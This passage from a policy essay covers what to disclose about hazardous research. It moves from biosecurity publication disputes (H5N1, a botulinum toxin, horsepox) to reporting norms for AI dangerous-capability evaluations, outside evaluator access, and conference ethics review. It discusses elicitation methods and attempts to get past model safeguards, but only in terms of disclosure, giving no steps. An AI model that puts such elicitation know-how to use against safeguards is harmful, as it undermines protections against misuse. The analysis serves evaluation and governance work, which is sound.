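People close to the decision gave different explanations for the reversal. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka thought the board had come to understand the work's value for public health. Kenneth Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that officials "couldn't make redaction work", because no agency would take on distributing the details. In a leaked letter about the meeting, according to CTV News, Michael Osterholm complained of a bias towards a solution that was "more about how to get us out of this difficult situation" than about a robust analysis of risk and benefit.

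Of the four criteria, usability had the most influence on the formal vote. The majority and the minority disagreed about whether a reader could use Fouchier's paper to make a dangerous virus, and the change since December came mostly from new information on that point. Availability mattered more in Geneva, where the familiarity of the methods was a reason to think redaction pointless. Time came up only in the board's concern with "near-term" misuse, and neither side said much about who the attacker might be.

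But the criteria only partly explain the outcome. The majority still thought that publication raised dual-use concerns, and it urged the government to build a channel for sharing sensitive results with selected people. Because no such channel existed, the board was comparing full publication with a version that would also have kept the details from health agencies. With a channel, the same estimate of the hazard might have led to a different vote. Thirteen years later, *Science* had such a channel for the study of DNA screening and used it.

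### A toxin sequence held back

In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that they wrongly believed no existing antitoxin could neutralise. According to Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, they consulted several US agencies, and the journal then agreed to publish the report without the toxin's genetic sequence. They also kept the sequence out of the public databases, and meant to release it once somebody had developed an antitoxin.

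Usability and availability were both reasons to withhold the sequence. Lewis and colleagues note that it might have been an attacker's easiest route to the toxin, and nobody else had published it. It was also easy to leave out, because doctors and health officials could understand the warning without it. The authors had proposed the restriction themselves, so the journal did not have to impose it.

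The condition for releasing the sequence was badly chosen, though, because withholding it until an antitoxin existed slowed other groups' work on one. The authors could have reduced this problem by giving the sequence to a few laboratories that work on antitoxins, or by setting a date to reconsider the restriction.

### The horsepox paper

Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that does not cause significant disease in people, and nobody has detected it in the wild since the 1980s. Scientists at the University of Alberta, funded by the drug company Tonix, rebuilt the virus from synthetic DNA as a possible smallpox vaccine. *PLOS ONE* published their paper in full on 19 January 2018. Some people worried that others could use the same approach to make smallpox.

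Noyce and Evans, two of the paper's authors, defended the decision in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018). They had informed the WHO and obtained a legal review, and four Canadian federal agencies had evaluated the paper at their request. They argued that talented scientists did not need their paper as a blueprint, since earlier publications described the main techniques, and that the work required advanced training, insider knowledge and scarce facilities. Volker Thiel, the academic editor who handled the paper, called the concern valid in *Synthetic viruses* (2018) but saw "no major change" in the likelihood that smallpox would return.

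The two arguments cover experts who need no help and novices who could not use it. They leave out trained people who had not yet put the existing information together, and who usually gain most from a description. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018) came close to making this point in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*. They concluded, in the wording that their erratum (2018) corrects, that much of the information was already in the literature, so the paper might add only to the abilities of "experienced actors". They offered this as reassurance, but experienced people are the ones a reviewer should worry about.

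Thomas Inglesby, who had signed the editors' statement in 2003, argued in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018) that the horsepox paper made smallpox technically easier to make and that its benefits did not justify this. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker still. If he is right, even a small hazard was hard to justify. The H5N1 papers, by contrast, had a plausible use for health agencies, and the board's majority relied on that use.

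The editors based their decision on availability and the skill of possible attackers, but they had little room for a compromise. The paper was mainly about how the team built the virus, so removing the method would have left almost nothing to publish. Rejecting the paper would not have kept the team's success secret either, because *Science* had reported it in July 2017.

The case for publication weakens over time. Noyce and Evans themselves reported that the cost of synthesising genes had fallen about 250-fold in ten years. They concluded that governments should control dangerous materials and products, since attempts to hold back a technology fail. They may be right, but the safety of the 2018 decision then depends on controls that the journal could not guarantee.

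### How often journals object

Such disputes are rare. Most of the published counts come from Rappert, who collected them up to early 2014.

| Organisation and period | Number examined | Flagged for security | Stopped for security reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASM journals, after the 2003 statement | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | None |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 | None |
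| Wellcome Trust (a British research funder), to the end of 2006 | Not published | 3 proposals | None |
| Wellcome Trust, 2009 to early 2014 | Not published | 2 proposals | None; both failed on scientific merit |

The two publishers flagged about one paper in 5,300 and one in 2,600. ASM's committee has asked authors to change manuscripts, but as of 2025 it had not rejected any on biosafety or biosecurity grounds, according to University of Michigan microbiologist Michael Imperiale. Zero refusals among 28 flagged papers does not establish that the publisher's editors would never refuse one, because editors who refused one flagged paper in ten would still refuse none of the 28 about 5% of the time.

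The simplest explanation is that very few biology papers are dangerous. Rappert offers several others. Many scientists do not recognise the potential for misuse. Editors usually assume that research will bring benefits but want evidence of a risk. They also judge papers one at a time, so each seems to add little to what is known. Publicity also affects what people notice. The Australian team behind the 2001 mousepox experiment said that earlier work by others, and their own later work, had also shown how to make viruses more lethal, but neither attracted much attention.

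Some authors may also change their work before an editor sees it. In a 2007 survey of American life scientists, nearly one in six respondents had changed which projects they took on, how they communicated results, or some other part of their work because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those approached completed the survey, and worried scientists were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be much lower.

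The counts therefore measure how rarely editors object, but not how often they are right. To learn that, security specialists would have to review a sample of unflagged papers. Rappert complains that reviewers seldom publish even the outcomes of their reviews.

### Whether publication is too late

Imperiale, who sat on the board during the H5N1 dispute, told the National Academies workshop that "the publication stage is way too late" to stop dangerous information. He thinks that most people who review papers for security do not know what to look for, and that authors can keep submitting a rejected paper until some journal takes it. He would rather train researchers to spot the problem before they begin. The board had similarly urged funders and institutions in March 2012 to deal with dual-use issues long before a manuscript exists.

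By the time an editor reads a paper, the authors' colleagues, their funders and often a conference audience know the result. Newspaper readers also knew the results of the milk-supply paper and the horsepox synthesis by that stage. Rappert points out that the 2005 papers on the 1918 flu virus followed a long series of funded and published studies, any of which could have prompted the question earlier.

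Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press replied that journals can and should be gatekeepers for information that ought not to spread widely, although he too wants risk analysis to start earlier. Checking again at publication is useful because some hazards appear only in the results. The mousepox team was trying to make a contraceptive for rodents, and a reviewer who read only the proposal might well have approved it. The later check is also useful because one laboratory's finding is not immediately available to everyone. Rappert argues that reproducing such work takes practical skills that spread slowly, which leaves some scope for limiting who acquires them.

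Early intervention can also do more damage, because a funder who refuses a project loses everything it might have found, while an editor who removes a page of methods loses only that page. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told the National Academies workshop that scientists know too little about the H5N1 viruses now circulating in birds and cows partly because research on them has been so difficult.

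Imperiale's argument is convincing against relying on journals as the main safeguard. It is a weaker reason for journals to stop checking, and he doesn't draw that conclusion, since he favours several imperfect layers of control. Resubmission is a more serious problem. One journal's refusal delays an attacker only until another journal accepts the paper, so checking at this late stage requires editors to apply similar standards.

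### What carries over to AI evaluations

The three cases suggest that a reviewer should first find out which part of a paper is hazardous and whether honest readers need that part. An AI evaluation often resembles the toxin report, because readers can understand a benchmark score without the answer key. A paper whose main contribution is a new elicitation method is closer to the horsepox paper, because removing the method would leave little to publish.

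The H5N1 decision also shows the value of questioning the authors. The board changed its reading of the manuscripts within about three months, after the researchers clarified what their viruses could do. Reviewers of an AI evaluation can ask similar questions in an afternoon, such as whether an elicitation set-up worked on other tasks or needed access that the public lacks.

The WHO meeting's objection to redaction applies only partly to safety evaluations. Redaction failed because laboratories in many countries needed the details. If evaluators find a weakness in a model that one company hosts, only that company has to act, and the evaluators can tell it directly. A finding that many developers, governments or DNA suppliers need is more like the H5N1 papers, and sharing it selectively requires an organisation willing to check who is asking.

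Journals' low rate of objection is a poor guide for AI evaluators. The 74,000 submissions covered all of biology, while evaluators of dangerous capabilities choose their subject because it is dangerous. A much larger share of their reports probably deserves a second look, even if most of those turn out to be safe to publish.

Journals also work slowly. Kawaoka's paper appeared more than four months after the board's first advice became public, whereas SecureBio delivered its report on GPT-6.2 Astra four days before the model's release. An outside panel could not have met in those four days unless someone had appointed it in advance.

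Academic scientists also have more reason than AI companies to accept an editor's changes, and usually do, because they need publications. An AI company can put a model report on its own website and loses little if a journal rejects it. The company may also want to publish less than it safely could. The 2003 statement hardly addresses this problem because its signatories were worried about papers that disclosed too much. Ordinary peer review gives some protection against disclosing too little, but a company's report on its own model normally has no referees. When *Science* considered the DNA screening study, its referees asked for sensitive details that the manuscript had left out.

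## How AI evaluators decide what to report

Model reports have no editors or referees, so their writers depend more than journal authors do on general rules about what to include. Industry, researchers and governments have all written such rules since March 2025. The rules agree about most parts of a report but not about elicitation. Readers need the details of elicitation to interpret a low score, but an attacker could reuse them.

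### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum sorts 18 parts of a biological evaluation into three tiers by who should receive them. It says evaluators should share something more widely only when they have high confidence that this will not create an information or attention hazard.

The public tier includes the research question, the field of biology, the test's general design, the participants' background, the models tested, example tasks, the analysis method, the main findings and the limitations. Most of these are too general to act on, and nobody could interpret the result without them. The Forum also recommends that evaluators who use a public benchmark publish their methods and results in full, presumably because an attacker can already download the questions. That reason doesn't apply to a new elicitation method tested on public questions, and the Forum does not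 explain which of its rules covers that case.

The trusted-network tier is for government agencies, vetted researchers, other developers and key suppliers. They may receive full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation of the results, and "model enhancements", the Forum's term for elicitation methods such as further training or extra software around the model. A full threat model may contain only public facts, but it assembles them into a plan, which was the government's complaint about the milk-supply paper. For the most serious threats, the Forum would withhold most of the threat model even from this network.

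It would also keep the detailed methods of uplift studies within the network or private. This looks too cautious for studies that use harmless stand-ins. Active Site has since published the detailed design of its laboratory trial with novices, which other researchers need to see the limits of what the trial could detect.

The private tier covers a particular model's weaknesses, private test sets, and the data developers used to make a model better at a biological benchmark. Only those who have to act on this information should receive it, such as the developer or a national security agency. The Forum's reasons for protecting the training data include "proprietary concerns" as well as misuse, so being in this tier doesn't by itself show that the data are dangerous.

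Eight of the 18 parts, including the models tested, the example tasks and the main findings, can change tier depending on the results, so evaluators can't settle a report's contents when they design the test. The Forum would withhold the name of a model with a serious weakness, but it would name a model that is already public so that outside security experts can help. These recommendations conflict when a public model has a serious weakness. If only the developer can repair the model, a private warning is usually better.

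The Forum's experts disagreed most openly about elicitation. Many wanted evaluators to publish their methods, but too few agreed for the Forum to put them in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the number of hours spent or general principles, such as giving the model tools. The number of hours doesn't measure how good the elicitation was, and a hundred hours on a poor method can give a capable model the same low score as a weak one.

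### STREAM and outside confirmation

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM from the reader's perspective. They consulted 23 experts and arrived at 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum level and one point for meeting its fuller level. The criteria measure the reporting rather than the test, so a report on a poor evaluation can score well if it lets readers see that the evaluation was poor.

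A report's threat model must name the type of attacker, the route to harm and the AI ability that would help. The team's sample text describes a small group with modest funds and at most an undergraduate science degree. Readers learn who might benefit from the AI model but not how, and they can probably still check whether the evaluation's questions suit the threat.

A report must also include one question with a sample answer, though evaluators may black out most of it. The sample text leaves out the organism, the aim and more than 1,000 words of procedure, but the rest still shows how demanding the task is. The evaluators add that the question was about average in difficulty.

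The minimum for reporting elicitation is a list of methods, covering how the evaluators prompted the model, which tools it had and how they chose among its answers. Full marks require a detailed description, with sample prompts if possible and the limits on the model's time and output. McCaslin and colleagues justify this by citing research in which a single technique raised a model's scores enough to rival those of much larger models. The same finding is the best argument for caution about publishing methods, because a technique that makes a model more capable for an evaluator may also do so for an attacker.

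STREAM lets a developer leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement about them. McCaslin and colleagues give three examples of details to leave out: how to acquire a weapon, how to accomplish a critical part of an attack, and specific facts about a pathogen that are not widely known. Only the last refers to how available the information already is.

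If an evaluator withholds its prompts but states that an outside body reviewed them, the value of that statement depends on what the outside body could do. Reviewers can tell whether the prompts are sensible by reading them, but they have to try others on the model to learn whether better ones exist. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get little technical information and only days to work. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

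Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, from sending the model questions to examining and retraining it. Deeper access makes a statement more credible, but more people then know how to get past the model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and suggest precautions from other industries, including temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and on-site rooms where evaluators read documents.

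### Government guidance

ISED's default is the opposite of the Forum's. Evaluators should "maximize transparency" but withhold datasets with hazardous content, findings from adversarial testing that could help malicious actors, and, to protect the test rather than the public, test questions that might end up in training data.

ISED wants evaluators to withhold hazardous datasets and instead describe how they built and checked them, possibly with invented examples. For adversarial testing, it wants them to consider what a reader could infer from the parts they publish. Checking for inferences is a better safeguard than a list of forbidden items, because a reader may be able to reconstruct a withheld answer from a detailed marking rubric. But ISED also wants evaluators to make their rubrics clear, so they would need to apply the same check when following that advice.

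The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary practices for the technical staff who run such tests. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends including confidence intervals or standard errors and not claiming more than the test supports.

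The NIST draft goes further than the other rules on releasing data. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", and supports its description of transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as something evaluators are beginning to release. It asks NIST to call transcripts a prerequisite for safety evaluation. In the Princeton researchers' tests of customer-service agents, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores would not have shown.

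Transcripts from a customer-service test are probably safe to publish, but in a test built on hazardous material, a transcript of a successful attempt gives readers the correct answer and the steps to reach it. NIST wrote its draft for language-model benchmarks in general, so someone testing dangerous capabilities has to combine it with rules like ISED's.

Evaluators can keep a record of their methods without publishing it. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine national governments and the European Union, issued joint guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), asks them to document every change they make to prompts and settings, the versions they discarded, and any attempt to get past safeguards, including the methods used and their effects. Without this record,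 they would have nothing to show an independent body or to publish later if the hazard of disclosure falls.

### Where the rules differ

The table compares the rules on three parts of a report.

| Part of the report | Frontier Model Forum | STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | ISED | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Full version for trusted networks only | Public: attacker, route to harm and AI ability | Public: purpose of the test and the risk it concerns | Document what the test measures and why |
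| Elicitation | Details for trusted networks; effort and general principles may be public | Public in detail; an outside body confirms anything withheld | Settings and prompts public, unless they could help an attacker | Document the settings |
| Results | Summary public; detailed interpretation for trusted networks | Public averages or maximums, with uncertainty | Public, with confidence intervals and limitations | Consider results for each question; transcripts an emerging practice |

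The differences come largely from which choice has to be justified. The Forum's rule requires anyone who wants to publish to be confident that it is safe, while ISED's requires anyone who wants to withhold to give a reason. Both rules lead to the same decision about a confidence interval or a hazardous answer key, because there is little doubt about either. Experts are unsure about elicitation, so the decision there depends on which rule applies.

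The gap may be smaller in practice because ISED's exception covers anything that "could" help an attacker. That includes almost any good elicitation method, so a cautious evaluator might withhold as much under ISED's rule as under the Forum's.

None of the rules calls for estimating what an attacker could do without the report. The Forum comes close when it treats public benchmarks differently, and so do McCaslin and colleagues when they exempt only facts not widely known. Otherwise, the rules classify information by type. A standard prompting technique that thousands of programmers use and one that took a team six months to find fall into the same tier, although publishing the standard one adds almost no hazard.

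### What developers reported in 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Tom Reed and two co-authors, October 2025) assesses three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. Reed and his co-authors chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because they were among the most detailed available. Two people scored most of the tests independently, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies could object.

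Some STREAM criteria are alternatives to each other, so at most 23 applied to any one test. The table shows how many criteria each report at least partly met on its best-reported test.

| Model report | Criteria met at least partly | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 19 |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one company's report, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven. Much of what individual reports left out was therefore information that another company had published, so the omissions are hard to explain by the hazard of disclosure.

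Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and left out human baselines. When Reed's team added expert scores from published research, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. One of these comparisons favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test. The expert scores change what the results mean, and because they were already public, repeating them would have given an attacker almost no help.

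The o3 report shows how much a test's format can matter. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. In the format that SecureBio later recommended, where the model must mark every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format apparently could not distinguish the two models. OpenAI's choice was understandable, since it stated which format it used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, but it still gave readers the wrong impression of how the models compared.

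Reed and his co-authors singled out three omissions that all the reports shared:

- **Example questions.** Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing one, so readers could not tell whether it tested recall or planning. A redacted example would have helped, and OpenAI had published one in 2024.
- **Full details of elicitation.** The companies may have wanted to avoid helping attackers, or to protect commercially valuable methods. Reed's team suggests publishing what they safely can and having an outside body confirm the rest.
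- **Results that would have changed the conclusion.** Anthropic gave a threshold for each test but did not explain how the thresholds combined. Companies may prefer to judge the evidence as a whole, which makes such conditions hard to write in advance.

Hazard is a strong reason only for omitting the elicitation details. Redacting an example question removes most of its risk, and knowing which score would have worried a company hardly helps an attacker.

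The STREAM comparison covers three reports from a few months of 2025, and Reed and his co-authors had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra report fits that impression, since it gives the number of items in a private test, their source and the form of the task, but that is one test. No one seems to have repeated the comparison for 2026 models. The closest work is *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting AI evaluations of all kinds. Its audit covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results and found systematic gaps in reporting. These gaps cannot show whether biological reports have improved, but they suggest that developers leave out basic details even where nobody fears an attack.

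### Claims that a model lacks an ability

Some of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted argue that evaluators should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability than when they claim it has one. Companies make such "inability" claims in safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They say that describing the test is less dangerous if the model really lacks the ability, and that outsiders need the details to check a claim on which safety depends. The Forum accepts that evaluators may publish little beyond the overall level of risk if the model has crossed a threshold.

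Readers need the elicitation details much more after a failure than after a success, because a single success proves that a model can do a task, but repeated failures don't prove that it can't. If a model fails all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 78% of the time. These figures apply only if the attacker uses the evaluators' methods, and a better prompt might raise the rate further.

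A company can usually release a model with fewer safeguards if it finds that the model lacks a dangerous capability, so it has more reason to avoid rigorous testing. Companies can also be tempted to overstate a model's dangerous capabilities, since such claims attract attention and investors. Outsiders should be able to check both kinds of claim, but wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability is more likely to put an unsafe product on the market.

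The argument that disclosure is less hazardous after a model fails an evaluation depends on the model really lacking the ability tested. If the evaluators missed the ability, attackers can learn from their report which methods to skip. Elicitation methods that fail on one model may also work on its successor. The answer key to a test on hazardous material is equally useful to an attacker whatever the model scored. The case for fuller disclosure therefore holds for elicitation methods, sample sizes and scores, but not for the answers.

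If the principle were applied strictly, the public would also learn less as models become more dangerous. OpenAI already treats its recent models as "High" for biological risk, so it no longer claims that they fall below that level. It can still claim that a model falls short of "Critical", the next level up, and that claim deserves the same scrutiny. Under a sensible version of the principle, a company would give full details on whichever threshold it says its model has not crossed, even if it withholds details about the one the model has crossed.

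### Rules written by the companies being tested

The Forum's members develop the models these evaluations test, and its brief presents the "preliminary thinking across FMF member firms". These firms know better than outsiders which details would help someone misuse their models, but they also benefit from publishing less, because details can expose weak testing, embarrassing results or commercial secrets.

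The Forum kept elicitation methods out of the public tier for lack of consensus, although many experts favoured publication. Under a precautionary rule, disagreement always favours withholding, so anyone with an interest in secrecy can help keep methods private by remaining unconvinced. This does not show that the objectors acted in bad faith, and the hazard of disclosure is real.

When developers agree that something is safe to publish, they go against their own interest, so the brief's public tier is good evidence of what is safe to disclose. Their agreement that something is too dangerous is weaker evidence, and outsiders should ask for the reasoning. The public tier is therefore best read as a minimum for disclosure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all members of the Forum, yet none of their spring 2025 reports contained the redacted example question that it had recommended in March.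 They had already agreed that the hazard was manageable, so they could not use it to justify the omission.

STREAM has a smaller version of the same problem. Two of its authors work at SecureBio and two at METR, organisations that test models for AI companies and depend on those companies for access. The group also consulted the companies and changed or removed criteria that reviewers flagged as sensitive. But it included university and policy researchers, and the standard asks for more than companies were publishing, which suggests that the companies did not control it.

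### What national institutes should share with one another

Most of these rules mention trusted networks, but someone still has to decide what to share within them. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers this question for the British and American AI safety institutes, which have closer access to the leading developers than their foreign partners do. She asks whether sharing a piece of information would benefit the network by building agreement, trust or the ability to run tests, and whether it could advance AI capabilities, reveal a company's secrets or, if leaked, harm national security.

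| Category | What it includes | Thurnherr's advice |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Standards for evaluations and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons in running an institute | Share by default |
| "Gray Area" | Detailed evaluation methods, early research, risk forecasts, test results once a model is on the market | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, company secrets, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers | Do not share with the whole network; perhaps share with a particular ally |

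Detailed methods are in the grey area because they include elicitation techniques. Other institutes could use the methods to run more tests, but a leak would help malicious actors draw out the same abilities. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. For example, if each of ten institutes had an independent 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%.

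ISED is more willing to share than Thurnherr. It suggests that evaluators could securely send even their methods for getting past safeguards to government institutes in the international network. The two probably differ because Thurnherr asks what serves the UK and the US, including their lead in AI, while Canada is more likely to receive such information than to supply it. A competitor's progress adds to marginal hazard only if it makes serious harm more likely, so some of Thurnherr's reasons for caution are about national advantage rather than hazard.

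She acknowledges that her categories are broad and need regular revision. One of them, "detailed evaluation methods", covers both a scoring script and an answer key, which an institute could easily separate. She also warns that institutes that share everything may adopt the same methods and make the same mistakes, so partners have a reason to develop some tests independently.

For the most hazardous tests, institutes could share the result without the method. An institute with a private test set could run it on a model that a partner is examining, then send the partner the score, its uncertainty and a description of the elicitation. ISED already considers the network's members suitable to hold private test sets, though mainly to prevent contamination. The partner would learn how the model performed without storing the questions, but it would have to trust the institute that ran the test.

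## Review before publication at conferences, preprint servers and AI companies

Evaluators are mostly left to apply reporting rules to their own work. But if they write up a test as a research paper or release its code, it may first be reviewed by a conference's referees, the screeners of a preprint server (a website where researchers post papers before peer review) or a panel inside an AI company. Each of these groups checks for something different.

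| Gate | What enters | Who looks | What they ask | What they can do | What slips past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conference | Finished papers | Referees, then ethics reviewers if a referee raises a concern | Does the paper breach the code of ethics? | Advise changes; in rare cases reject | Papers that no referee flags, or that are already online |
| Computer-security conference | Finished papers with an ethics statement | Referees, sometimes an ethics committee | Did the authors act responsibly, and why are they withholding anything? | Ask for changes or reject | Statements that name a risk and do nothing about it |
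| Biology preprint server | Manuscripts, usually before peer review | Screeners, with more scrutiny for riskier papers | Could this be dangerous? | Refuse to post | Hazards that a quick reader does not recognise |
| arXiv | Manuscripts, usually before peer review | Volunteer moderators | Is this scholarly work on the right subject? | Refuse or reclassify | Most hazards in a competent paper |
| AI company | Models, code and reports | Staff, sometimes invited outsiders | Would release make harm easier? | Filter, restrict, delay or withhold | Anything the company does not submit to its own review |

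### Ethics review at AI conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at three annual conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. All three ask their ordinary referees to flag papers that raise ethical concerns. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) describes three ways to handle these concerns: leave them to the referees, pass them to senior members of the program committee, or recruit a separate ethics committee. A separate committee can include specialists in privacy, security or philosophy, but it sees only the papers that referees flag.

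Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, a referee or area chair (a senior researcher who oversees a group of papers) can flag a paper for a possible breach of the conference's Code of Ethics. A committee of ethics reviewers then comments, and the authors can reply. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the program chairs can in extreme cases, whatever its scientific quality. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked ethics reviewers to take up to five papers each, mostly between 6 and 20 July. NeurIPS says that it has rarely rejected papers on ethical grounds, and that it gave those authors guidance and invited them to resubmit. Its track for papers on evaluations and datasets follows the same overall process.

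Under ICML's 2026 review form, unaddressed ethical problems can also affect a paper's ordinary score. They rule out the top two marks and can justify the lowest. For its 2026 conference, ICLR gave reviewers until 26 November 2025, about two weeks after it released the first reviews, to flag concerns about papers.

### Whether the conferences ask about marginal hazard

Neither NeurIPS nor ICML asks what an attacker could do without the paper. Under the NeurIPS code, authors should consider foreseeable misuse, release high-risk models with safeguards, and follow the system owner's disclosure procedure if they expose a security flaw. They should also provide enough information for others to reproduce their results. The code gives no guidance on whether preventing misuse or enabling reproduction should prevail when evaluators have found a powerful elicitation method. The journal editors did not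 resolve this conflict in their 2003 statement either.

ICML's *Research Ethics* asks authors to discuss risks directly associated with their methods, but says that speculative or unforeseeable uses of general-purpose methods may fall outside the scope of the work. This is sensible for most research, since someone could misuse almost any method. But elicitation methods are also general-purpose, so a referee could easily treat an attacker's use of one as speculative. ICML lists weapons as an example of an application that authors should discuss, so referees are much more likely to flag a paper that tests a model on weapons questions than one that improves the model's answers on every topic.

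In 2023, ICLR sent papers that raised concerns about potentially biased technologies, including language models, to the program chairs instead of the ethics committee if the authors had not deployed the system and there was no immediate harm. A method description seldom causes immediate harm, because someone first has to read it and act on it.

ACL Rolling Review, a shared refereeing service for conferences on language technology, has the nearest thing to a comparative test. Its *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* defines a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. The baseline is therefore what researchers usually do, not what attackers can already obtain. If researchers routinely published ways around models' safeguards, a new one could be within the norms and still give attackers something they didn't already have.

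### How many papers referees flag, and what follows

Referees flag a few papers in every hundred. The NeurIPS counts below come from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) and NeurIPS (2023). The ICLR count comes from *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026). ICLR (2026) reports accepting 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of the total, so it must have received about 19,500.

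| Conference | Submissions | Flagged for ethics | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% |
| ICLR 2026 | about 19,500 | 1,100 | 5.6% |

These rates are far higher than those biology journals report for security concerns, but the flags cover every kind of ethical problem. In the main track of NeurIPS 2023, referees flagged 122 papers for discrimination or bias, 91 for privacy and security, and 76 for inappropriate applications. No category covered the misuse of a published method, so the counts do not show how often referees worried about it. Referees flagged 11% of papers in the datasets and benchmarks track that year, against 3.2% in the main track, which suggests that a paper presenting a new evaluation is more likely than average to get additional review.

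Referees also fail to flag some papers that they should. In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers searched the submissions for keywords late in the process and found unflagged papers on generating faces or voices, and others that used datasets their creators had withdrawn. A keyword search works when the problem has a name, but it would probably miss a new elicitation method, because the paper might contain no alarming words.

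Flagging a paper for ethics review rarely stops its publication. In 2021 NeurIPS accepted eight flagged main-track papers on condition that specified changes were made, and eventually published all eight. It rejected one other paper on ethical grounds because the authors could not have made the changes in time. Most of the other flagged papers received advice, often to add a discussion of the risks. One common problem was that researchers had attacked a publicly deployed system without properly notifying those responsible for it. Ethics reviewers can do a lot about this, because the authors still have time to notify them before publication.

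Nishi and colleagues looked for later public versions of flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and found them for 446 papers. In 217, the authors had made no visible change related to the concern, and in another 153 they had mainly changed the wording. Only 76 (17%) had changes to the methods or procedures, such as restricted access to data or an added safety evaluation. In the 25 review histories that the researchers read closely, authors often made concessions while referees could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection.

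The study leaves out papers that authors abandoned because of a flag, so it may understate the effect. Some flags were probably mistaken. At NeurIPS in 2021, when two ethics reviewers read a flagged paper, both found no problem in about a third of cases. The flags at ICLR also mostly concerned matters other than hazard. Still, the contrast with the eight conditional acceptances suggests that an ethics committee that wants a hazardous detail removed may do more good by accepting the paper without the detail than by rejecting it. A conference can insist on changes while authors want their paper accepted, but it loses that influence once it rejects the paper.

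ICLR publishes all submissions and reviews after its decisions, so rejecting a paper does not keep it private. NeurIPS and ICML publish a rejected paper only if its authors agree. Nishi and colleagues found 2,498 flagged papers by searching ICLR's public reviews for a ticked box, and anyone could run the same search. Most of those papers would be no use to an attacker, but a referee who explains in a public review why a method is dangerous creates an attention hazard. NeurIPS reduces this risk by not publicly labelling flagged papers during the review, and if a paper is accepted, its authors choose whether to publish its ethics reviews.

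### Computer-security conferences

The leading computer-security conferences ask more of every author. USENIX Security, for example, requires each paper to discuss its ethics, and expects authors to share artefacts such as code and data or explain why they cannot. This suits a judgement of marginal hazard better than a flag does, because authors have to give reasons for what they hold back and referees can challenge those reasons. Authors, who know the work best, also have to think about risks that referees might miss.

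A required statement can still lack substance. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviews papers on AI agents that carry out cyber attacks, a subject where nearly every author has reason to consider misuse. The results below are shares of all the papers reviewed.

| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Protects the researchers' own laboratory environment | 91% |
| Recognises that others could misuse the work | 57% |
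| Releases source code or prompts | 50% |
| States both harms and benefits | 44% |
| Reports countermeasures | 15% |
| Documents weighing harms against benefits and reaching a decision | 7% |

The researchers took much more care to contain their agents than to consider what readers might do with them. Releasing the code may have been the right choice in many cases, since defenders can use it to test their own systems. But only 7% of papers showed how the researchers decided, so readers of the rest cannot tell whether anyone considered the question.

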